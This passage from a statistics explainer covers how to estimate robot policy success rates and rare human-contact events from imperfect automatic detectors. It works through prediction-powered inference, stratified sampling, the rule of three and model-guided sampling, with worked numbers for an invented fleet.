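| Rogan–Gladen, borrowed error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, each model's own error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
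| PPI++, each model's own labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting with borrowed error rates increased the raw labels' error in both subjects. In biology, *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Measuring the error rates separately for each model took twice as many labels. The correction then no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval was more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right with the smaller number of labels, but its biology interval did not contain the true difference.

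Fiedler's simulations, with a true difference of five points, show the same pattern. PPI++ stayed close to 95% coverage. When the two models' values of *J* were 0.3 and 0.6, the Rogan–Gladen estimator with shared error rates had more bias and lower coverage than the raw labels. Fiedler also shows that PPI++ becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator when adapted to use another model's labels, so it offers no special protection against borrowed labels.

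The same thing can happen when an engineer compares two robot policies. If the labeler has the same error rates on both, the corrected difference is the difference in machine rates divided by *J*. For the invented fleet, this correctly turns an apparent gain of 16 points into 25. But suppose a new policy succeeds 75% of the time, just like the old one, and its failures are harder to see, so specificity falls from 0.68 to 0.58. The machine rate rises from 80% to 82.5%, and the correction enlarges this false gain from 2.5 points to 3.9.

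Fiedler recommends measuring *J* for each model before sharing error rates between them, and reporting the difference in *J* with an interval. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing, because the interval in the math test included zero and the borrowed correction still failed. Measuring *J* also requires human labels for the new model, and an auditor who has those can estimate its success rate directly.

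## Correcting a success rate with prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the machine success rate with a random sample of human checks from the same fleet. Survey statisticians call this correction a difference estimator. In a 2023 *Science* article, Angelopoulos and four colleagues extended the idea from averages to quantities such as regression coefficients and gave it its current name.

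### The machine average plus the rectifier

Let *Y* be an episode's reference label and *F* its machine label, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The machine has labeled all *N* episodes, and reviewers have checked *n* of them at random. Three averages are then available. *M* is the average machine label over all episodes, *m* is the average machine label over the checked episodes, and *y* is the average reference label over the checked episodes. The PPI estimate of the success rate is

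*M* + (*y* − *m*)

The part in brackets is the *rectifier*, the average difference between reference and machine labels.

Suppose reviewers check 400 random episodes from the invented fleet. By chance, the sample contains 310 machine successes, slightly fewer than the 320 expected. Reviewers find 31 false successes among the 310 and 13 missed successes among the 90 machine failures. The rectifier is (13 − 31)/400, or −4.5 points, so the PPI estimate is 80% − 4.5 points = 75.5%.

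The estimate is unbiased because the machine's average error cancels:

E[*M* + (*y* − *m*)] = E[*F*] + E[*Y*] − E[*F*]
= E[*Y*]

This holds for any detector, even one that labels episodes by tossing a coin, as long as the sample is random and the reference labels are correct. The checked episodes must also be new to the detector, since a detector that learned from them would probably make fewer mistakes there than elsewhere, and the rectifier would be too small. An engineer who has to use the same human labels for training and correction can use cross-fitting, which means training on one part of the labels, measuring the rectifier on the rest, and then swapping the parts.

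Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance as

Var(*F*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *F*)/*n*

With 100,000 machine labels, the left-hand term is negligible. In the invented fleet, the difference *Y* − *F* is −1 for the 8% of episodes that are false successes, +1 for the 3% that are missed successes, and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.11 − 0.05² = 0.1075, compared with 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 for *Y* itself. With 400 checks, the standard error is 1.64 percentage points for PPI and 2.17 for human labels alone.

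A weak detector can make PPI less precise than using the human checks alone. In the earlier example of assembly tasks, the detector had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60, and the true success rate was 60%. The difference *Y* − *F* has a variance of 0.39, compared with 0.24 for *Y*, so with 400 checks PPI raises the standard error from 2.4 to 3.1 percentage points.

### Choosing how much weight to give the machine

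Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, addressed this problem by multiplying the machine labels by a number *λ*:

*y* + *λ*(*M* − *m*)

In this form, the estimate starts from the human average and adjusts it for chance differences between the checked episodes and the fleet. If the checked episodes have a lower share of machine-labeled successes than the fleet, they probably have a lower share of real successes too, so the estimate should go up. The estimate equals the human average when *λ* is 0 and plain PPI when *λ* is 1. Any *λ* fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, because *M* and *m* have the same expected value.

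When *N* is large, the variance is

[Var(*Y*) + *λ*² Var(*F*) − 2*λ* Cov(*Y*, *F*)] / *n*

This is a quadratic in *λ*. Its derivative is zero, and the variance lowest, at

*λ* = Cov(*Y*, *F*) / Var(*F*)

This is also the slope of a regression line that predicts the reference label from the machine label. (For smaller *N*, the formula has an extra factor of 1 + *n*/*N* in the denominator, which here is 1.004.) In the invented fleet, the covariance is 0.72 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.12 and the variance of the machine labels is 0.16, so the best *λ* is 0.75. Putting this value back into the variance gives

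Var(*Y*)(1 − *R*²) / *n*

where *R*² is the squared correlation between machine and reference labels. It is 0.48 here, so the standard error from 400 checks is 1.56 points.

In practice, the auditor estimates *λ* from the same 400 episodes. The sample above gives 0.756. The table compares the resulting estimates.

| Method | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 292 / 400 | 73.0% | 68.6% to 77.4% |
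| PPI | 80% − 4.5 points | 75.5% | 72.3% to 78.7% |
| PPI++ | 73.0% + 0.756 × (80% − 77.5%) | 74.9% | 71.8% to 77.9% |

A rough estimate of *λ* adds little variance, because the variance curve is flat near its minimum. For this fleet, every value between 0.5 and 1 gives a standard error of at most 1.64 points. For the weak assembly detector, the best *λ* is 0.19, which gives a standard error of 2.40 points, just below the 2.45 from human labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction of the same detector had a standard error of 12.5 points. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI++ intervals are never wider than those from human labels alone.

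### Why PPI++ adds nothing to the weighted table

The standard error of 1.56 points is the same as for 400 checks divided between machine successes and machine failures in proportion to their numbers, which can be shown with a few lines of algebra.

Let *a* be the share of checked machine successes that are real successes and *b* the share of checked machine failures that are real successes. The human average is then *y* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*m*. For yes-or-no labels, the regression slope *λ* is simply *a* − *b*, which is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 in the invented fleet. Substituting both into the PPI++ formula, and ignoring the factor of 1.004, gives

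*b* + (*a* − *b*)*m* + (*a* − *b*)(*M* − *m*) = *aM* + *b*(1 − *M*)

The right-hand side is the weighted table, with each group's success rate multiplied by the group's known size. An auditor who sorts a simple random sample by machine label and weights the groups this way gets exactly the PPI++ estimate. In large samples, this is the best estimate available from a yes-or-no label.

A larger gain requires more information from the machine. Many detectors, such as Chen's RoboJev, produce a score as well as a label. Suppose the invented detector gives a score of 0.96 to 60,000 machine successes, 0.72 to the other 20,000, and 0.15 to all machine failures, and that each score matches its group's true success rate. Using the score as *F* instead of the label would raise *R*² from 0.48 to 0.53 and lower the standard error from 1.56 to 1.49 points.

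Overconfident scores do little harm to this correction. If the detector gave the first group a score of 0.999, the standard error would still round to 1.49 points. In the earlier Neyman allocation example, using the same overconfident scores to decide how many checks each group should get raised the standard error to 2.00 points. The correction is more robust because it compares the scores with human labels, and *λ* shrinks if the scores are uninformative. Allocation happens before there are any labels to compare the scores with, so bad scores lead reviewers to check the wrong episodes.

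### Stratified PPI

A single *λ* assumes that the machine labels are equally informative everywhere. Navasardyan and colleagues found instead that detectors do well when an object visibly moves and approach chance when success depends on contact. The following split of the invented fleet is consistent with its original totals:

| | Real successes labelled success | False successes | Missed successes | Real failures labelled failure | Total |
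|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick-and-place | 46,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 |
| Contact tasks | 26,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 40,000 |

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, handle such differences by computing a separate PPI++ estimate in each stratum and weighting the results by stratum size:

Σ *W*ₕ [*y*ₕ + *λ*ₕ(*M*ₕ − *m*ₕ)]

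The best *λ* is 0.90 for the pick-and-place episodes and 0.50 for the contact tasks, so the estimate relies on the machine much more in the first group. (If the strata were the machine's yes-or-no labels themselves, *M*ₕ and *m*ₕ would always be equal and the correction would vanish, leaving the weighted human average.)

The auditor can also move checks to the stratum where the corrected labels still vary most. The rule resembles Neyman allocation, but it uses the standard deviation of what the machine fails to explain:

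*n*ₕ proportional to *W*ₕ × (standard deviation of *Y* − *λ*ₕ*F* in stratum *h*)

This standard deviation is 0.18 for pick-and-place and 0.42 for the contact tasks. The contact tasks are the smaller stratum but should get 244 of the 400 checks.

| Design | *λ* | Checks: pick-and-place / contact | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| PPI++, simple random sample | 0.75 | about 240 / 160 | 1.56 |
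| Strata with a shared *λ* | 0.75 | 240 / 160 | 1.54 |
| Strata with separate *λ* | 0.90 and 0.50 | 240 / 160 | 1.49 |
| Separate *λ* and best allocation | 0.90 and 0.50 | 156 / 244 | 1.37 |

In the last row, 400 human checks combined with the automatic labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,000 human labels alone would. Most of the improvement comes from how the checks are allocated.

Fisch and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the second row is never worse than the first, whatever the strata, provided the checks are proportional to stratum size. The two are equal only if every stratum has the same average human label and the same average machine label. The last row has no such guarantee in practice, because nobody knows the standard deviations before the review. Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the machine's confidence scores. If those scores are wrong, the intervals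 still keep their stated coverage in large samples, but they may be wider than under proportional allocation.

The paper tests the method on summaries written by a language model, on answers with cited evidence, and on photographs of galaxies that a classifier had scored as spiral or not. Each test divided the items into ten strata by machine score and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. Compared with human labels alone, PPI++ shortened the intervals by about 10% on the summaries, 20% on the answers and 25% on the galaxies. Stratified PPI shortened them by about 20%, 30% and 35% at best. With 300 human ratings of the summaries, its intervals were about as narrow as those from 600 human ratings without machine scores. The paper's simulations show that stratified PPI's advantage comes from differences between strata. When two strata had different biases or amounts of noise, PPI++ was barely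 better than human labels alone, while stratified PPI was much better. When the strata were alike, the two methods performed equally.

These tests don't show how much PPI contributes, because Fisch and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain weighted average of human labels from the same ten strata. Liu and colleagues made that comparison in 2026 on eight data sets that compare chatbot answers, labelling a quarter of each. Without score strata, a fitted correction reduced the average squared error by 5% to 38%. With ten score strata, the same kind of correction, fitted separately in each stratum, increased the error by 3% to 9%.

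The correction adds little after stratification because both use the same scores. Items in the same stratum have similar scores, so the scores explain little of the remaining variation in outcomes, and estimating ten values of *λ* from few labels adds noise. Liu and colleagues also calculated the best possible *λ* for each stratum from the complete human labels, which no auditor would have. Even with those values, the correction reduced the error by only 1.0% to 5.3% on the chatbot comparisons and on 19 question-answering systems. Corrections that allowed a curved relationship between scores and outcomes did no better on the chatbot comparisons.

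For a robot fleet with a few hundred checks, this is a good argument for stratifying by score or task and taking the weighted average of the human labels. PPI is more useful when the sample already exists and the auditor can't redraw it by score, or when there are only enough checks for a few coarse strata. In the task example above, scores or labels still vary widely within each stratum, and PPI can use that variation to make the estimate more precise.

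### Planning the number of checks

The variance formula also predicts how many human labels an audit will need. For the same precision, PPI++ needs 1 − *R*² times as many as an analysis that uses only human labels. Chen, Guo and Li give the rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about *R*². For the invented fleet, this agrees with the weighted table, where 400 checks give the same precision as about 770 human labels alone.

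Few publications report *R*² for a yes-or-no detector, but the auditor can calculate it from sensitivity, specificity and the expected success rate. If *p* is the true success rate, *q* the machine success rate and *J* the sum of sensitivity and specificity minus one, then

*R*² = *J*² × *p*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *q*)]

The table applies the formula to a fleet that succeeds 75% of the time. Without automatic labels, about 470 human labels would give a standard error of two percentage points.

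| Sensitivity and specificity | *R*² | Labels for a standard error of two points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 112 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 | 201 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 330 |
| 0.70 | 0.13 | 411 |
| 0.60 | 0.03 | 455 |

The savings fall quickly as the detector gets worse. A detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average for the best FailBench model, would save only about a quarter of the labels. Published rates tend to be too optimistic for a new site, so the auditor should plan with a lower figure or one from a local pilot. If the detector is worse than expected, the interval will be wider than planned but still valid.

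The same rule applies to tests. Suppose the fleet's owner claims an 80% success rate, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of rejecting that claim at the 5% significance level if the true rate is 75%. This takes about 590 human labels without machine labels, or about 310 with PPI++. To compare two policies, the auditor can compute a PPI++ estimate for each, with its own human checks and its own *λ*, and subtract. The variances add, so 400 checks per policy would give the difference a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if both policies resembled the invented fleet. If both policies attempt the same starting scenes, the auditor can instead apply PPI++ to the difference in outcome within each pair. The gain from PPI++ then depends on how well the machine labels predict those differences, which can be much better or worse than how well they predict each policy's outcomes.

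Chen, Guo and Li worked through three medical data sets. In each, a predictor trained on one part of the data supplied the predicted labels, and the planned test needed 80% power to detect a fixed difference.

| Quantity | Predictor | *R*² | Machine-labelled items | Human labels needed alone | With PPI++ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mix of two pancreas cell types | donor identity | 0.14 | 500 | 785 | 740 |
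| Mix of two pancreas cell types | activity of one gene | 0.97 | 500 | 785 | 325 |
| Average blood pressure | age, body measurements and other data | 0.26 | 2,000 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of skin images with melanoma | image model | below 0.05 | 10,000 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

With the gene predictor, the rule of thumb gives a saving of 97%, but the actual saving is 59% because the rule assumes that machine labels greatly outnumber human ones. The test needs information from 785 cells, and 500 machine-labelled cells can't replace more than 500 human labels, however accurate the predictor is. In simulations, 10 to 20 machine labels per human label were enough to get most of the possible gain, and the invented fleet has 250 per human label.

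The melanoma predictor has an AUROC of 0.83 but saves almost no human labels, because only 1.8% of the images show a melanoma. When positive cases are this rare, a detector can rank images fairly well and still explain very little of the variation in a yes-or-no outcome.

### Very small samples

The PPI++ interval needs enough labels for its normal approximation and its estimates of *λ* and the variance to be reliable. Chen, Guo and Li found noticeable departures from their formulas with fewer than 20 human labels. In one simulation with 20 labels and a detector with 95% sensitivity and specificity, the formula overstated the power of the test by about 10%.

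A more accurate detector makes the problem worse, because a small sample is more likely to contain no detector errors. If the invented detector is right on 89% of episodes, a random sample of 20 will contain no errors about one time in ten. The rectifier and its estimated variance are then both zero, so PPI would give the machine rate of 80% with an interval less than one point wide, as though the detector were perfect. With a detector that is 95% accurate, more than a third of 20-episode samples would produce this result.

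Finite-sample intervals avoid this failure. They guarantee their stated coverage for any number of independent random checks, using only the fact that each label lies between known limits. The simplest version comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for the largest variance possible within those limits. For 400 human labels between 0 and 1, it gives a 95% interval of ±6.8 points. For PPI, the difference *Y* − *F* can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a label, so the interval for the rectifier grows to ±13.6 points. The machine labels have reduced the actual variance, but this does not shorten the Hoeffding interval. Newer methods, such as the one by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, adapt to the variance in the data and give much shorter intervals.

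### Simulated trials as the cheap measurement

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) uses PPI with finite-sample intervals to estimate how well a robot policy performs on real hardware. Its method, SureSim, runs the policy many times in a simulator and repeats a small share of the trials on a real robot. The simulated results serve as the machine labels and the real results as the reference labels. The rectifier is the average difference between the two on the paired trials.

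The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations to put a tomato on a plate, and the test measured how well it handled the other objects. They scored each real trial from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), with partial credit in between. An object's real score was its average over five starting positions. For its simulated score, they ran 20 slightly shifted versions of each starting position and averaged the results, because a single simulated run was a poor guide to a single real one.

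They then drew 60 of the objects at random, added up to 700 simulated objects from another collection, and repeated the draw 100 times. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. The average width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 with real trials alone to 0.16. SureSim needed over 25% fewer real trials than testing on hardware alone to reach the same precision.

The researchers also tested π₀, a general robot policy they had trained further on seven objects. Its results depended on where the objects started.

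| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tomato policy, five starting positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π₀, three starting positions | −0.05 | none |

The fourth position was hard in both simulation and reality, and including it produced most of the correlation. On the three easier positions, the policy usually succeeded, and the simulator could not predict which objects would be difficult. The real scores varied less than the differences between real and simulated scores, so adding simulations could not help.

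The savings are smaller than the *R*² rule predicts. Squaring the first two correlations gives 0.52 and 0.35, about twice the savings Badithela and colleagues obtained with 60 pairs. SureSim fixes *λ* at 1, and its finite-sample intervals are more cautious than the normal approximation behind the rule. More simulations would not raise the savings to the predicted level, because the random error of the 60 paired differences sets a lower limit on the interval's width. In a check with π₀ that reused simulated objects, SureSim approached this limit within 5,000 simulations.

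The coverage guarantee also assumes that the real and simulated objects come from the same population. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection, which the researchers filtered for similar categories and shapes, so the assumption holds only approximately. A fleet audit can meet this assumption more easily because the auditor draws the checked episodes from the same list that the machine labelled.

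A brief search found no published study that applies PPI to the labels of a robot success detector. Policy evaluations already use such labels in other ways. For example, *RoboFQE* (2026) estimates a policy's performance from recorded attempts without running the policy. When the recordings have no outcome labels, a vision-language model labels each attempt from its final image before training begins. The PPI formulas apply unchanged to a success detector, but how much human labeling they would save on a real fleet remains unmeasured.

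### False-positive rates and sensitivity

The false-positive rate and sensitivity are ratios, and the number of real failures or real successes in the denominator is itself unknown. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI to such quantities. The auditor calculates the rate three times, once from the human labels on the checked episodes, and twice with machine predictions in place of the human labels, on the checked episodes and on all episodes. The corrected rate is

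human-based rate + *ω* × (machine-based rate on all episodes − machine-based rate on checked episodes)

The weight *ω* has the same role as *λ*. The method works for any estimate, such as a rate or AUROC, whose error in large samples behaves like an average of one contribution per episode. With the best *ω*, the large-sample variance is never higher than that of the human-based rate.

An auditor gains nothing by using the detector's own yes-or-no labels as the machine predictions. If the machine label stands in for the true outcome, no machine-labelled failure has the label "success", so the machine-based false-positive rate is 0% on any set of episodes and the term in brackets is always zero. For the same reason, the machine-based sensitivity is always 100%.

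Using probabilities solves this problem because an episode with a success probability of 0.90 counts as 0.90 of a success and 0.10 of a failure, so the machine-based false-positive rate depends on which episodes are in the sample. The table gives large-sample standard errors for a simple random sample of 400 episodes from the invented fleet, where the true false-positive rate is 32%. The standard errors assume that the probabilities match the true success rates of their groups.

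| Machine predictions | Standard error of false-positive rate (points) |
|---|---:|
| none | 4.7 |
| yes-or-no labels | 4.7 |
| 0.90 for machine successes, 0.15 for machine failures | 3.8 |
| 0.96, 0.72 and 0.15, by confidence | 3.6 |

The third row equals the standard error from proportional stratification by machine label, as it did for the success rate. A second detector, or a model that also uses force data, could predict the outcome better than the audited detector.

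The auditor can check some episodes at a higher rate than others, such as those the machine labeled as failures. To account for this, Zou and colleagues weight each checked episode by one over its sampling probability when computing both the human-based and machine-based rates on the checked episodes. The machine-based rate on all episodes needs no weights. To estimate a rate for only the unchecked episodes, the auditor can instead weight each checked episode by its odds of not being checked.

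Both versions assume that an episode's chance of being checked by a person depends only on recorded information, such as the machine label, the site or the task. If operators chose which episodes to check, the auditor must estimate that chance with a model of how they chose. The corrected success rate can be biased if the model is wrong, for example because operators picked episodes that looked odd in a way no sensor recorded.

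## Rare safety-critical events

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 invented episodes contain unwanted contact between the robot and a person. A contact detector flags 300 episodes, 60 of which contain such contact. The other 240 are false alarms, and the remaining 40 episodes with contact are among the 99,700 that the detector did not flag.

This detector labels 99.72% of episodes correctly, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.90%. The detector's sensitivity is only 60%, and the 40 contacts it misses barely affect any fleet-wide average. A general audit is also unlikely to reveal them, since a random sample of 400 episodes has about a two-in-three chance of containing no contacts. Standard PPI adds little, because the flags explain only about 12% of the variation in the true labels.

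Reviewers can watch all 300 flagged episodes to determine which contain real contacts. They also need to find out how many contacts the detector missed.

### The rule of three

If 99,700 unflagged episodes contain 40 contacts, reviewers who check a random 400 of these episodes will find no contacts about 85% of the time. The estimated contact rate for unflagged episodes and its usual standard error are then both zero, even though the detector missed 40% of all contacts.

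An upper bound is more useful here. If a share *p* of the unflagged episodes contain contact, the chance that *n* random checks all come back clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher the rate, the smaller this chance. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 400 clean checks, this gives 0.746%, or about 744 missed contacts. The *rule of three* is a shortcut for the same calculation. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. Here that is 0.75%, or about 750 contacts. The detector's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 7% to 100%.

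| Clean checks | Exact bound | Rule of three | Missed contacts allowed by exact bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 2,942 |
| 400 | 0.746% | 0.750% | 744 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.300% | 298 |
| 5,000 | 0.0599% | 0.0600% | 60 |

These bounds are one-sided because the main concern in a safety audit is how high the rate could be. They put the whole 5% chance of error on the upper side, whereas the Clopper–Pearson intervals for error rates allowed 2.5% on each side.

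*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small drug trials and uses it to choose a sample size. In its example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug lose some hearing. If seven patients receive an added treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. For a robot fleet, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged episode in 10,000 contains contact would require checking about 30,000 unflagged episodes and finding no contact in any of them.

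If reviewers do find contacts, the exact binomial bound is the rate at which finding that many or fewer would have a 5% chance. For *x* contacts in *n* checks, it solves

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over *k* from 0 to *x*

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* episodes out of *n*. For rare events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 4.7 after one contact, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

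The formulas assume that reviewers recognize every contact they watch. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were. If reviewers notice only half of the contacts, 400 checks that find none are consistent with a rate as high as 1.5%, instead of 0.75%.

No realistic sample can show that the detector missed nothing. If a single contact remained among the unflagged episodes, a random sample would need to include 95% of those episodes to have a 95% chance of finding it.

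### Two ways to spend 5,000 checks

Now suppose the team can check 5,000 unflagged episodes in addition to the 300 flagged ones. A random sample of that size would contain two contacts on average. If reviewers find exactly two, the upper bound is 6.3/5,000, or 0.126%, which is about 126 missed contacts.

The team could also use other signals to choose which episodes to review. Emergency stops, jumps in motor current, operator complaints or a person standing very close to the arm might mark 2,000 of the unflagged episodes as risky. Suppose reviewers watch all 2,000 and find 35 contacts, then check 3,000 random episodes from the other 97,700 and find none. Five contacts remain in that larger group, so the random check had about an 86% chance of finding none.

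Reviewers watched every episode in the risky group, so its count of 35 contacts has no sampling error. For the other 97,700 episodes, the upper bound on the contact rate is 3/3,000, or about 98 contacts. Adding the 35 gives an upper bound of 133 contacts overall.

| | Random draw | Risk strata |
|---|---:|---:|
| Checks among the 2,000 risky episodes | about 100 | 2,000 |
| Checks among the other 97,700 | about 4,900 | 3,000 |
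| Contacts found | 2 | 35 |
| Upper bound on missed contacts | 126 | 133 |
| Lowest sensitivity consistent with the bound | 32% | 31% |

The risk strata produce 35 recordings that engineers can use to improve the detector, and they show that its sensitivity is at most 60 out of 95, or 63%. But they don't improve the worst case, because reviewing the risky group takes 2,000 checks away from the much larger group, where the remaining uncertainty lies, and each clean check there then has to represent more episodes.

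The small difference between 126 and 133 is partly due to chance. A random draw that found no contacts would give a bound of 60, and one that found four would give about 182. If the 3,000 low-risk checks included one contact, the combined bound for the risk strata would rise to about 189. The auditor should choose the design before seeing any results, because picking the lower of two bounds afterwards would make the reported bound too optimistic.

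### Assumptions and sensors that lower the bound

Almost three quarters of the 133 comes from the 97,700 low-risk episodes. If we assumed only that contact is rarer there than in the risky group, where the rate was 1.75%, the low-risk episodes could still include about 1,700 contacts.

The bound can be tightened by assuming that many of these episodes could not have involved a person. Suppose a floor scanner and the door log show that nobody was within reach of the robot in 60,000 of them. If the 3,000 clean checks are all drawn from the other 37,700, the upper bound for that group is about 38 contacts, and the combined bound falls to 73. With the same 60,000 episodes excluded, a random draw of 5,000 would contain about five contacts and give a bound of about 83. Stratifying by risk now gives the tighter bound, provided that the scanner and the log are right.

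The auditor could also assume that the risk signals catch some minimum share of the contacts the detector misses. If that minimum is 80%, the 35 contacts found are at least 80% of the total, so the total is at most 43. This limit depends almost entirely on the assumption, because the human checks alone don't rule out signals that catch only about a quarter of the missed contacts.

A sensor can provide evidence for such an assumption if engineers test it separately. Suppose the robots have a pressure-sensitive skin, and engineers press a padded dummy against them in 60 different ways. If the skin registers all 60 contacts, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than about 5%. If reviewers then confirm 39 contacts among the episodes in which the skin registered something, they can expect it to have missed about two more at most. Engineers can learn more about the miss rate from 60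 staged contacts than from thousands of random episodes, because each staged contact tests the sensor. The staged contacts have to resemble real ones, though, including light touches and touches on parts the skin doesn't cover. This test also wouldn't reveal whether the skin stops recording when an impact cuts the robot's power.

Without such evidence, only more checks help. Ruling out ten or more contacts among the 97,700 low-risk episodes would take about 25,300 clean checks.

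### Model-guided selection

Risk strata use a few broad groups. *Active statistical inference*, which Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, introduced, gives each episode its own sampling probability, which is higher where a model is less certain. Let *π*ᵢ be the probability that reviewers check episode *i*, and let *ξ*ᵢ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. With *F*ᵢ for the machine's prediction and *Y*ᵢ for the reference label, the estimated event rate is

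(1/*N*) Σ [*F*ᵢ + (*Y*ᵢ − *F*ᵢ) × *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ]

The sum starts with the machine's predictions for all episodes and adds the errors that reviewers find, each divided by its episode's sampling probability, as in the weighted table. Because *ξ*ᵢ/*π*ᵢ averages 1, the estimate is unbiased as long as every probability is above zero. When all the probabilities are equal, the method is ordinary PPI.

The probability *π* of sampling each episode for review affects the variance only through the average of (*Y* − *F*)²/*π*. This average becomes very large if the machine makes an error in an episode with a tiny *π*. The best *π* is proportional to the typical size of the machine's error, which nobody knows in advance. For yes-or-no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès approximate that size with the uncertainty score 2 × min(*p*, 1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's probability of an event. The score is 1 when *p*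 is 0.5 and close to 0 when *p* is near 0 or 1. In their tests on opinion surveys, census records and protein data, active inference saved up to 80% or more of the labels that a classical analysis would need.

This score works badly for rare events, even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose the model gives each of the 2,000 risky episodes a contact probability of 1.75% and each of the others 0.005%, and all of them are machine-labeled "no contact". A risky episode is then about 340 times as likely to be checked as a low-risk one. With 500 checks, the estimated number of missed contacts has a standard error of 89, the same as with a random draw. The auditor finds more of the risky contacts, but each contact found in the low-risk group counts as more than 1,500 in the estimate, which exactly cancels the gain.

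Sampling in proportion to the square root of *p* is much closer to the best rule for rare events. It makes a risky episode only about 18 times as likely to be checked, and the standard error falls to 43.

A smaller standard error doesn't guarantee a reliable interval. In the earlier design with 2,000 risky and 3,000 low-risk checks, the estimate of missed contacts has a standard error of about 13, compared with 28 for a random draw of 5,000. But 86% of the time, reviewers find none of the five low-risk contacts. The estimate is then 35 with an estimated standard error of zero, so the usual 95% interval excludes the true value of 40. The interval contains 40 only about 14% of the time, compared with about 87% for the random draw. The exact bound of 133 avoids this problem. The usual interval relies on large-sample theory, as do the sensitivity estimators from Zou and colleagues, and that theory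 doesn't guarantee coverage when the sample contains so few events.

### The credit card fraud test

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure on real data. Zrnic and Candès's sequential method goes through the records in a fixed order, deciding whether to check each one, and cannot return to a record it has skipped. Pro-Active Inference instead chooses each new check from all the remaining records and updates the model after every label.

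One of the eight data sets in the test contained 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent. The researchers drew 1,000 samples at each of several sizes and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate. The smallest samples used 2.5% of the transactions, or about 3,560 labels.

| Method | How it chooses transactions to check | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---:|
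| Human labels alone | at random | 92.1% |
| PPI | at random | 92.1% |
| Sequential active inference | by model uncertainty, in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Pro-Active Inference | by model uncertainty, from all remaining records | 64.6% |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing | guided by a model, from all remaining records | 63.4% |

Even a random sample of this size contains fewer than six frauds on average, which probably explains why random selection also fell short of 95%. The much larger shortfalls appeared only when a model guided the selection. PPI used the same initial model and kept updating it, but its coverage matched that of human labels alone. This suggests that model-guided selection, rather than the use of predictions, caused most of the loss of coverage.

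Wu and colleagues suspect that confidently missed frauds made the problem worse, though they did not run an experiment to isolate this effect. The initial model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. Such a transaction can have a low chance of review, but if reviewers do check it, its large weight raises both the estimated fraud rate and the estimated standard error. A sample without any of these frauds gives an estimate that is too low and an interval that is too narrow, and nothing in the sample reveals either error. The calculation for the invented fleet shows that this mechanism can cause severe undercoverage.

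The outcomes were more common in the other seven data sets, where all methods achieved close to 95% coverage. Pro-Active Inference was more precise than random sampling on five of the seven and less precise on two, so guided selection can waste labels even when its intervals are valid.

### Minimum probabilities and exact bounds

Zrnic and Candès recommend mixing the guided rule with a uniform one, so that no sampling probability gets close to zero:

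*π* = (1 − *τ*) × guided probability + *τ* × uniform probability

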